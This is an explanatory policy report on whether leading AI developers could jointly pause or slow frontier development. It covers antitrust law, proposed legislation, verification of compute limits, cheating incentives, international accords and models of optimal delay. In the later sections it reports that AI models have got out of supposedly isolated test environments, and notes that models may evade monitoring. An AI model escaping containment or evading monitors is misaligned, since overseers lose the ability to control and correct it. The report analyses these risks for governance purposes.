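American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Safety doesn't fit easily into that comparison. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition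 itself was harmful.

European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, and it names those that limit or control "technical development" as an example. Companies can defend such an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and preserves real competition. A pause that every leading developer joined would have trouble meeting the last condition.

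Regulators have pursued carmakers for agreeing to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American manufacturers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike pollution controls, which protect the public, the AI held back by a pause might endanger it. But a pause would also delay useful improvements, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give them.

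The law still allows any company to pause by itself and rivals to jointly ask a government to regulate them all. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the *Buist* plaintiffs don't object to that. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells them whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan but doesn't prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

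### The exemption that companies want

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubts that the companies are sincere in asking for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The EU's top antitrust official thinks competition reduces the risk from AI (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

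The most detailed proposal comes from two US senators, the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about serious AI security risks and agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI. The risks include weapons development, loss of human control, theft by a hostile state, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes any of these likely.

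Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They wouldn't need its approval, and the notice would stay secret. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that their exclusive purpose was to reduce the risk, with at most an "insubstantial part" of the conduct serving any other purpose. That would be hard to prove for companies that might also save money or protect their market position by slowing down.

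The Attorney General could still ask a court to block a pause that was likely to increase AI security risks overall. The bill counts dangerous AI development by hostile states as one of those risks, so an Attorney General who agreed with Treasury Secretary Bessent could argue that any pause would help China.

Lawmakers introduced the bill in both chambers on July 23, 2026. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors in the House. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, by Latta, a House Republican, has similar wording. There is no public sign that Congress or the antitrust agencies had granted an exemption by early December. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

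Most antitrust experts in a November survey opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that if regulators let safety outweigh competition, companies would soon ask them to do the same for other social goals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

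Guidance may come sooner than a law. In February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on new guidance for collaborations between businesses. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that favors free markets, urged them to include safe harbors (conduct they would promise not to challenge) for work on AI safety.

It isn't clear how much an antitrust exemption would change. Just Security calls antitrust fears a central factor deterring AI developers from cooperating on these risks, though it says rivalry may also limit cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models a year before a plan for a similar exchange collapsed in 2026, so the law is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the collapse. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI supports the bill partly because companies would "lose the excuse for staying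 silent", as quoted by Senator Banks's office (2026).

### Pausing when a test fails

Even if developers were free to agree, they would still need to decide when to stop. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed using failed safety tests as the trigger in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and tells the others, who pause related work. The developers then study the capability, add safeguards and resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

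The main advantage of stopping together is that it gives developers less reason to run easy tests or explain away bad results. A developer that stops alone after a failed test may lose its place to a rival, but it keeps its place if everyone stops. A published test result is also easier to recognize than a rival's pause, which Irving thinks is too ambiguous to act on.

False alarms would be a problem. Suppose five developers each test four models a year, and all five pause if any test finds a dangerous capability. If each test has a 2% chance of wrongly finding one, the chance of at least one unnecessary pause in a year is 33%. Developers could reduce this chance by repeating a failed test before everyone stops, although a dangerous model might do harm in the meantime.

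Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Why developers pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public puts pressure on them after a failed test | A developer can ignore bad publicity |
| Agreement | They have promised one another to pause | Most likely to break competition law |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests all their models, and they have agreed to pause if any fails | Still an agreement, and one auditor's mistake affects everyone |
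| Law | The government requires tests and a pause after a failure | Slow to pass, and doesn't reach foreign developers |

There was a rough test of a voluntary joint slowdown in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that its model Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra, but no leading rival announced a pause in response. A slowdown required by law avoids the antitrust problem, because companies don't need to agree with one another to obey the same law.

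### What inspectors could measure

A limit on large training runs is relatively easy to check because such runs need so much equipment. Suppose an agreement banned runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and is busy 40% of the time would take about 7,900 years to reach that limit, so a developer that wanted to reach it in three months would need more than 30,000 of them. Including cooling, the chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes.

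A data center of that size is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing, since a developer could claim they were answering customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a copy of part of the model they were working on. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to confirm that the records explained the saved copies. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

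Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a banned run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips 95% of the time. If it used only 100, that chance would fall to 26%.

| What inspectors want to know | How they could find out | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centers are | Satellite images, power use, building records | Exists |
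| Who has the chips | Sales and customs records, location checks | Exists in part; smuggling leaves gaps |
| How much computing a training run used | The developer's own report | EU law already requires notice above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Whether that report is true | Saved copies of the model, repeated training steps | Research |
| How much AI is speeding up AI research | Internal records, staff interviews, experiments | Early, and dependent on the company's help |

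In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggest combining several verification methods, including whistleblower programs and monitoring devices attached to chips, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Many of the technologies they describe still needed to be built or seriously tested at the time.

A limit on automated AI research would be much harder to check than a limit on large training runs. One large training run uses thousands of connected chips for weeks, but agents can run many small experiments on whatever chips are free. Their work looks much like the ordinary programming that agents do for developers' customers on the same equipment. A better algorithm may also be only a few lines of code, which staff could memorize and take elsewhere.

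Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as research. An AI agent that fixes a fault in a company's training software is doing routine maintenance, but the fix may also speed up work on the next model. METR needed extensive private data to estimate how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which was cooperating. A hostile company would be much harder to assess, and a foreign government would be even harder.

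The limit that would matter most during recursive self-improvement is the hardest to verify. Even training limits are becoming harder to define, because much of reinforcement learning consists of models generating attempts at tasks, which uses chips in much the same way as serving customers. A cap on the total number of chips would be simpler to check, but it would restrict medical research and customer service along with dangerous work.

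### When cheating pays

Detection and punishment can partly replace each other. Suppose n equally capable developers agree to pause, and the first to build AGI will eventually win a prize worth 100. If they all keep the agreement, each has an equal chance of winning later, worth 100/n. A developer that secretly carries on will win the whole prize unless somebody catches it, which happens with probability d. If it is caught, it loses its model and its place in the race, and pays a fine of F. Keeping the agreement is better when

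dF > 100(1 − d) − 100/n

The left side is the fine a cheat should expect to pay, and the right side is what it should expect to gain from cheating, before subtracting the fine. The table gives the smallest fine that would deter cheating, as a share of the prize. In the last column, a developer outside the agreement has a 50% chance of winning while the others pause, which halves the value of keeping the agreement.

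| Developers in the agreement | 20% chance of detection | 50% chance | 80% chance | 50% chance, with an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150% | No fine needed | No fine needed | 50% |
| 5 | 300% | 60% | No fine needed | 80% |
| 10 | 350% | 80% | 13% | 90% |

If two developers agree to slow down and a cheater has a 50% chance of being caught, the risk of losing their place in the race is enough to deter both from cheating. Adding members to the agreement makes cheating more tempting, because each has a smaller chance of winning honestly. A competitor outside the agreement has a similar effect, which is one reason American companies worry about an agreement that leaves out China.

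The left-hand column shows why fines can't make up for poor inspection. If AGI is worth more than the companies trying to build it, none of them could pay a fine of one and a half times its value. But these figures count only private gain. A developer that also fears catastrophe needs less deterrence. If it would rather wait as long as the others do (an assurance game), it may need only good evidence that they are waiting.

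Having more members also makes it more likely that someone will cheat undetected. If each member has a 5% chance a year of doing so, the chance that nobody does in a given year is 90% with two members, 77% with five and 60% with ten.

The companies couldn't easily impose such fines themselves. European law makes an anticompetitive agreement void, and American courts generally won't enforce one either. Schiff and Banks's bill would protect companies from antitrust claims over a qualifying pause, but it contains no penalty for a company that abandons one. A government could punish its own companies, but no court could reliably fine both America and China. If one country broke the agreement, the obvious penalty would be for the other to resume development, which would restart the race.

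### What companies and governments have signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most prominent agreement among American companies. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. It starts from the view that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

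The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team is to confirm that these controls work, an independent outsider is to assess them, and an independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the whole system. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and left open whether the measures should eventually become law (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

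The accord doesn't limit the pace of development. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei called it only "a start". The promised meetings could help companies develop shared tests, but the accord would not protect them under antitrust law if they used a meeting to agree on a delay.

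The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an older promise announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, go further on paper. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, said they wouldn't develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and none has to stop because another's model has crossed one.

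On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web reported that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. So the Paris Call doesn't limit the pace of development.

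Britain's Manchester Compact is still only a proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that Britain would seek the agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham wants countries to agree that people must always control AI, but the announced aims don't include a speed limit. One could follow if countries decided they couldn't keep control of AI that improved itself faster than a certain rate.

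By November, the American and Chinese governments had set up a dialogue on superintelligence, and they have also moved towards an incident hotline. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack by the other, but it wouldn't oblige either to slow down. President Trump has rejected wider cooperation.

### What China has said

Chinese policy documents give some support to safety rules but none to a joint slowdown. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for risk-based testing and for making sure that "AI always remains under human control". It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain. America's restrictions on chip exports to China are an obvious target.

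In July 2025, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that called for international cooperation on both development and safety, and proposed a world AI cooperation organization. In August, its State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. In September, a Chinese standards committee issued the second version of an AI safety framework, which added preventing loss of control to its principles. China can want AI to spread quickly through its economy and also want it to stay under human control, but these documents don't propose limiting how fast frontier models improve.

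China would not necessarily refuse a limit on AI training. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That was a much easier promise, since neither country wanted to give up that control. A training limit would require both to give up something they want, and China might see it as a way to keep America ahead. American negotiators could make the limit more attractive by offering access to chips, but more chips would also help China cheat.

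### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists agreed on a joint pause soon after they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into bacteria that can live in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg put off the experiment. By 1973 a simpler technique had made such work possible in many laboratories.

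In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The signatories included several of the people best placed to do this work, and they had already accepted the restriction themselves.

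About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. They replaced it with rules that matched the precautions to the danger. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them, and the participants advised against the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents didn't happen.

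Berg recalled that researchers had observed the pause everywhere. It restricted them fairly little, since it covered a few kinds of experiment and they could work on other things. They also expected a meeting within months to decide how to resume. The field was small, and the community could punish a scientist who ignored the pause without signing a treaty, because that scientist would have needed colleagues to share materials, journals to publish the results and public bodies to fund the next project.

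AI developers depend much less on one another's approval. They can keep their methods secret, pay for their own research and sell the results. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most scientists in his field had worked in public institutions in the 1970s, and that agreement would be harder once many worked for companies.

An early commercial race supports his view. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were competing with a Harvard group to clone the gene for insulin. They used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified for the purpose. They later said they had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved alternative, but the episode became public only months afterwards.

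The biologists also had an easier technical problem than AI developers do. They could list the experiments that worried them, weaken the bacteria and keep them in sealed rooms. AI developers can't list in advance everything a more capable model might do, and a model may look for ways out of its test environment. Biologists could also study the danger on a small scale before going further, while tests on today's models may miss a danger that appears only in more capable ones.

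The pause didn't restrain governments working in secret. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, but the Soviet government was building up Biopreparat, an organization that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no system of inspections. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989.

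## Whether delay would make AGI safer

A joint slowdown is worthwhile only if developers can use the time to make AGI safer. How long they should wait depends on how quickly safety work lowers the risk and how serious the drawbacks of waiting are.

### How long to wait

As an illustration, suppose that AGI built today would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that every two years of safety work halve that chance. Each year of waiting costs 1% of the value at stake, because people die whom AGI might have saved or because something else goes wrong in the meantime. The first year of waiting is an easy choice, since it lowers the risk by about nine percentage points. Later years remove less, and the developer should build when

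yearly fall in risk = yearly cost of waiting × chance of success

The chance of success belongs in the condition because a delay wastes only the value that the developer would otherwise have obtained. If the risk halves every H years, it falls each year at a rate of 0.69/H times its current level. With a yearly cost of c, the condition holds once the risk is down to

c/(c + 0.69/H)

| Time for the risk to halve | Yearly cost of waiting | Best wait | Risk left |
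|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1% | 2.7 years | 0.7% |
| 2 years | 1% | 7 years | 3% |
| 2 years | 5% | 2.5 years | 13% |
| 10 years | 1% | 12.5 years | 13% |
| 10 years | 5% | None | 30% |

In the last row, the developer should build at once despite the 30% risk, because waiting a year would lose more than it saved. Bostrom's model uses the same logic but measures loss in years of life, whereas here the loss can be of any kind.

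Nobody knows any of the three inputs. The starting risk matters less than the halving time, because it changes how long a developer should wait but not the risk at which it should build. A developer that starts at 60% should wait for one more halving than one that starts at 30%, then build at the same final risk. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. If the risk halves every two years and delay causes a 1% annual loss, a developer that starts at 50% should wait a little over eight years, and one that starts at 30% should wait seven. A mistake about the halving time matters more. If the risk actually halves every ten years, a developer that starts at 30% and builds after seven years will face a risk of 18% when it expected 3%.

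The loss from waiting depends on who waits. For humanity as a whole, 1% a year is a reasonable guess, because it is slightly above the yearly death rate. A single company also has to count the chance that a less careful rival builds AGI first, and with rivals a few months behind, it can't secure a seven-year delay alone. The model therefore suits a group of developers that can delay together.

### What developers could do with the time

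Amodei expects that giving developers an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk from AGI, because they could study current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks a pause made little sense when people called for one in 2023, because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

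If he is right, the halving time was very long in 2023 and is much shorter now. A pause in 2023 might still have helped with work that didn't depend on the models, such as training researchers or writing laws, but it would have done little for alignment research.

In the illustration, Amodei could be right even if, as Lifland argues, getting the risk very low takes many years. Two years would cut the risk from 30% to 15%, a great reduction, but reaching 1% would take about ten. This is harder to reconcile with Amodei's November essay, where Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". To go from 30% to 1% in two years, the risk would have to halve about every five months.

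Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that well-run companies with moderate caution can make AI acceptably safe. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that they will be enough for superintelligence. Each extra month should help if developers only need to apply known methods carefully, but if they need an idea nobody has had yet, years of careful work might barely reduce the risk.

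Anthropic's research in 2026 gives some support to both views. In May, Kutasov and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that some alignment training carries over to very different situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models almost entirely stopped misbehaving in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

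In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. So although Kutasov and colleagues found methods that can work, developers can't yet rely on them.

We can't tell from either finding how quickly the risk halves. But the result about direct training shows how a developer with only a few weeks could be tempted to train the model on known failures, test it on similar ones and wrongly conclude that the problem was gone. Researchers need time to find out whether an improvement holds in situations the training didn't cover.

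The delays under discussion are short compared with the waits in the table. Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If the risk halves every two years, a five-month delay would lower it from 30% to 26%.

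### Estimating how productive safety research is

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan, an economist, estimates this from the judgments of Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. The group expects that going from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a strict safety regime, which Gan treats as a 12-month pause at the start, the chance would be about 40%.

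In Gan's model, both figures hold only if each month of safety research removes 8.3% of the danger from every later AI system. The danger then halves about every eight months, three times as fast as in the illustration. But this rate is calculated from a forecast, so it would be wrong if the forecasters were wrong.

Gan then asks whether a regulator could guarantee both that the combined danger from the three leading companies never exceeds about 5% a month and that no capability arrives more than a year late. Meeting both limits would require cutting the most capable model's danger 57-fold, which is nearly six halvings. Even if a company used all its computing power for safety, this would take 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both limits.

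Delay can also increase the risk. Gan separates the danger of running an existing model, which adds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. Slower development means running each model for longer, which increases the first danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which builds on Gan's analysis, finds that delay reduces the risk only if the extra safety knowledge outweighs the extra exposure.

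Companies could also do more safety work without any delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from customers to safety researchers while capability research continues on schedule. In the main example, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. Slowing capability research as well would reduce the risk by at most one more percentage point, given Gan's limit on how much service customers may lose. A developer that says it needs more time should therefore explain why it uses so little of its computing power for safety now. But a 51% chance of catastrophe is still terrible, so developers would need more time even if they did more safety work.

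### Aligning AI or slowing it down

People who want to reduce the danger from AI have to divide their money and effort between alignment research and attempts to slow its development. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated this choice by exchanging statements in private and revising them until both were willing to publish. cousin_it's statement opens with activism to slow the race. By the end, each had persuaded the other on many points, and their positions were much closer.

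The waiting model gives one reason why such a debate might end that way. The remaining risk depends on how many times it halves, which is the time available divided by the halving time. With six months available and a two-year halving time, a 30% risk falls to 25%. Either doubling the speed of safety research or delaying another six months would lower it to 21%. Faster research avoids the extra wait, but the risk will fall little if there is almost no time for safety research or if nobody uses the time to do it.

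The choice then depends on which is easier to get, and people may judge the two by different standards. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* argues that in alignment research "mountainous challenges are met with enthusiasm for mountainous efforts", while people take the difficulty of slowing AI down as a reason not to try. Doubling the output of alignment research within six months would also be extremely hard, because few experienced people are available to hire and results like Lindsey's suggest that much of the work might not produce anything useful.

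### Chips and ideas that pile up during a pause

Another objection is that delay creates an overhang, a stock of unused chips and ideas that makes progress much faster when development resumes. Belrose's worry about a sudden leap after a pause is a version of this objection.

Under Gan's assumptions, an overhang could cancel more than half of a 12-month pause. Gan assumes that a company's computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of capability research. After a 12-month pause, research would therefore restart at double speed. Work that would have taken 18 months would then take about 11, so the pause would delay its completion by only about five months. Safety researchers would gain a year during the pause but have seven fewer months in the more dangerous period afterward.

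This calculation assumes that companies keep buying chips while they can't use them to build better models, and that nobody limits how they use those chips afterwards. If researchers also continued to improve algorithms in the meantime, progress after the restart would be even faster.

Gan proposes controlling how development restarts after a pause. A company would spend a year using all its computing power for safety, then follow its original development schedule one year late. By then it would have four times as much computing power, so keeping to the old pace would take only an eighth of it instead of half, and the company could use the rest for more safety work. In the model, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes.

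This version is hard to imagine as a business plan because it gives customers nothing for 30 months. A milder version, with seven and a half months of safety work at the start, would reduce the value customers get from five years' service by about 4%, but it relies on safety research being as productive as Gan assumes. Both versions also need someone to stop companies from using their spare chips to catch up.

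Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose letting AI development continue but limiting companies to using 15% of their computing power for capability research. Independent auditors would check how they used the rest. In one example, a company uses 64% for capability research before the cap. If its total computing power doubled every six months, 15% of the total would match the original amount after about a year. That fits their rough estimate that the cap would delay rapid self-improvement by a year, which they think is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting. Companies would still use their chips to serve customers under the cap, so they would still have revenue and a reason to invest.

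wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears the opposite of an overhang, because a pause would scare off investors and leave only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. If that is right, few new chips would pile up during a pause, and the restart would be gradual. Someone who opposes a pause can't rely fully on both arguments, because one needs investors to keep buying chips and the other needs them to stop.

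### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Amodei's bacteria comparison could justify waiting for better models at every stage, since the next model will always resemble a superintelligence more closely than the current one. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) uses similar reasoning to defend the late pause in his Plan C, which he calls dangerous. The pause would let careful companies do alignment research with AIs that are almost superintelligent.

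In Gan's scenario, a late pause could be very dangerous because three quarters of the risk falls in the last three of the 18 months, when the most capable models are running. If every company stopped development just before the end but kept its models running, the chance of catastrophe in the first month of the pause would be about 45%, before allowing for anything researchers learned in that month. A year-long pause at the start would add less than two percentage points of risk. These figures depend on Gan's assumption that half of the danger comes from running existing models. A late pause would look much better if companies could study a near-superintelligent AI in secure isolation, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have already got out of test environments that were supposed to be isolated.

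Researchers also have plenty left to study in today's models. If these models are as rich a source of insight as Amodei says, a delay would be useful even before stronger ones exist. Some findings may not apply to a superintelligence, though, and researchers can't be sure in advance which will.

Stronger models could also help by doing safety research themselves. This reduces the need for delay only if AI speeds up safety research at least as much as capability research. Suppose that AGI is two years of capability work away at today's speed, and that AI makes capability research four times as fast but safety research only twice as fast. AGI then arrives in six months, after one year's worth of safety work instead of two. If the risk starts at 30% and halves with every two years' worth of safety work, it is 21% when AGI arrives, rather than 15%. Delaying AGI by another six months would lower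 the risk to 15%.

AI probably speeds up capability research more than safety research, because an AI can quickly measure whether a change made a model faster or better at programming. It's much harder to check whether a change made a model more trustworthy. In Gan's scenario, which is an extreme case, capability research becomes 28 times as fast over the 18 months while safety research stays at the same speed.

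If AI does speed up safety research, each month of delay becomes more valuable. With a 1% loss for each year of delay, if the risk halves every six months instead of every two years, the best wait falls from seven years to less than three, and the final risk falls from 3% to under 1%. Carlsmith similarly thinks automated alignment research would help a lot, because human researchers are too few and too slow, but that how much time the AIs have still matters.

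In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks little of this time is left. He expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027, and suggests early 2028 as a median date for superintelligence if nobody slows down. If the leading company doesn't solve alignment during that rapid progress, he thinks avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months, which is close to the opposite of Alexander's timing.

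### Recognizing that AGI is safe enough

A developer could wait for a fixed time or until it had solved the problem. Suppose that alignment depends on a discovery with a 29% chance of arriving in any year, and that this discovery would cut the risk from AGI from 30% to zero. A developer that can't tell whether it has made the discovery faces the same choice as in the first example, and should wait seven years and accept a 3% risk. A developer that can tell should build as soon as it makes the discovery, which takes about three years on average and leaves no risk. Better ways of judging safety would therefore let developers build AGI both sooner and more safely.

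One way to organize that judgment is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator checks it for gaps.

For an AI model, the main claim might be that it won't cause a catastrophe while the company uses it for research. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) discusses several ways to support such a claim. A developer could show that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that security and monitoring would stop the model if it tried, or that the model can be trusted not to try. The developer could also rely on the judgment of another AI that it had good reason to trust.

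METR's October review of Anthropic relied mainly on the models' weakness, and that argument won't work for AGI. Monitoring also becomes less reassuring as models get better at evading it. AGI developers would therefore depend more on showing that they could trust the model, and they have the least evidence for that.

Testing alone can't show that an AGI is safe. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 independent trials without a failure. Nobody can run such trials when a single failure would be a catastrophe, so a safety case has to rely on lower-stakes tests and on arguments that their results would still hold when the stakes are high.

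Somebody must also decide what "safe enough" means. The AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting each company to a 1% chance per month of causing a catastrophe. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would still have an 11% chance of causing one, and with three such companies the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 30%.

Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training or use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, through a clearly defined process. Lifland agrees that they should have this power, but expects decisions to be disputed because the science of risk assessment is so weak. For now, he would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than make the pace depend on safety cases. Inspectors can check such a limit more easily than they can measure the chance of a catastrophe, but it sets how fast companies may go without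 ensuring that the result is safe. If safety research is slow, AGI will arrive on the same date but be more dangerous, whereas a regulator that required a convincing safety case would make developers wait.

Someone other than the developer also has to judge whether the safety case is convincing. If the developer judges its own case, its optimism is still the only check on its decision. An independent regulator would be a better judge, but it would need technical staff whom the companies are also trying to hire. If China and America had paused together, each government would also want to examine the other's safety case before agreeing to a restart.
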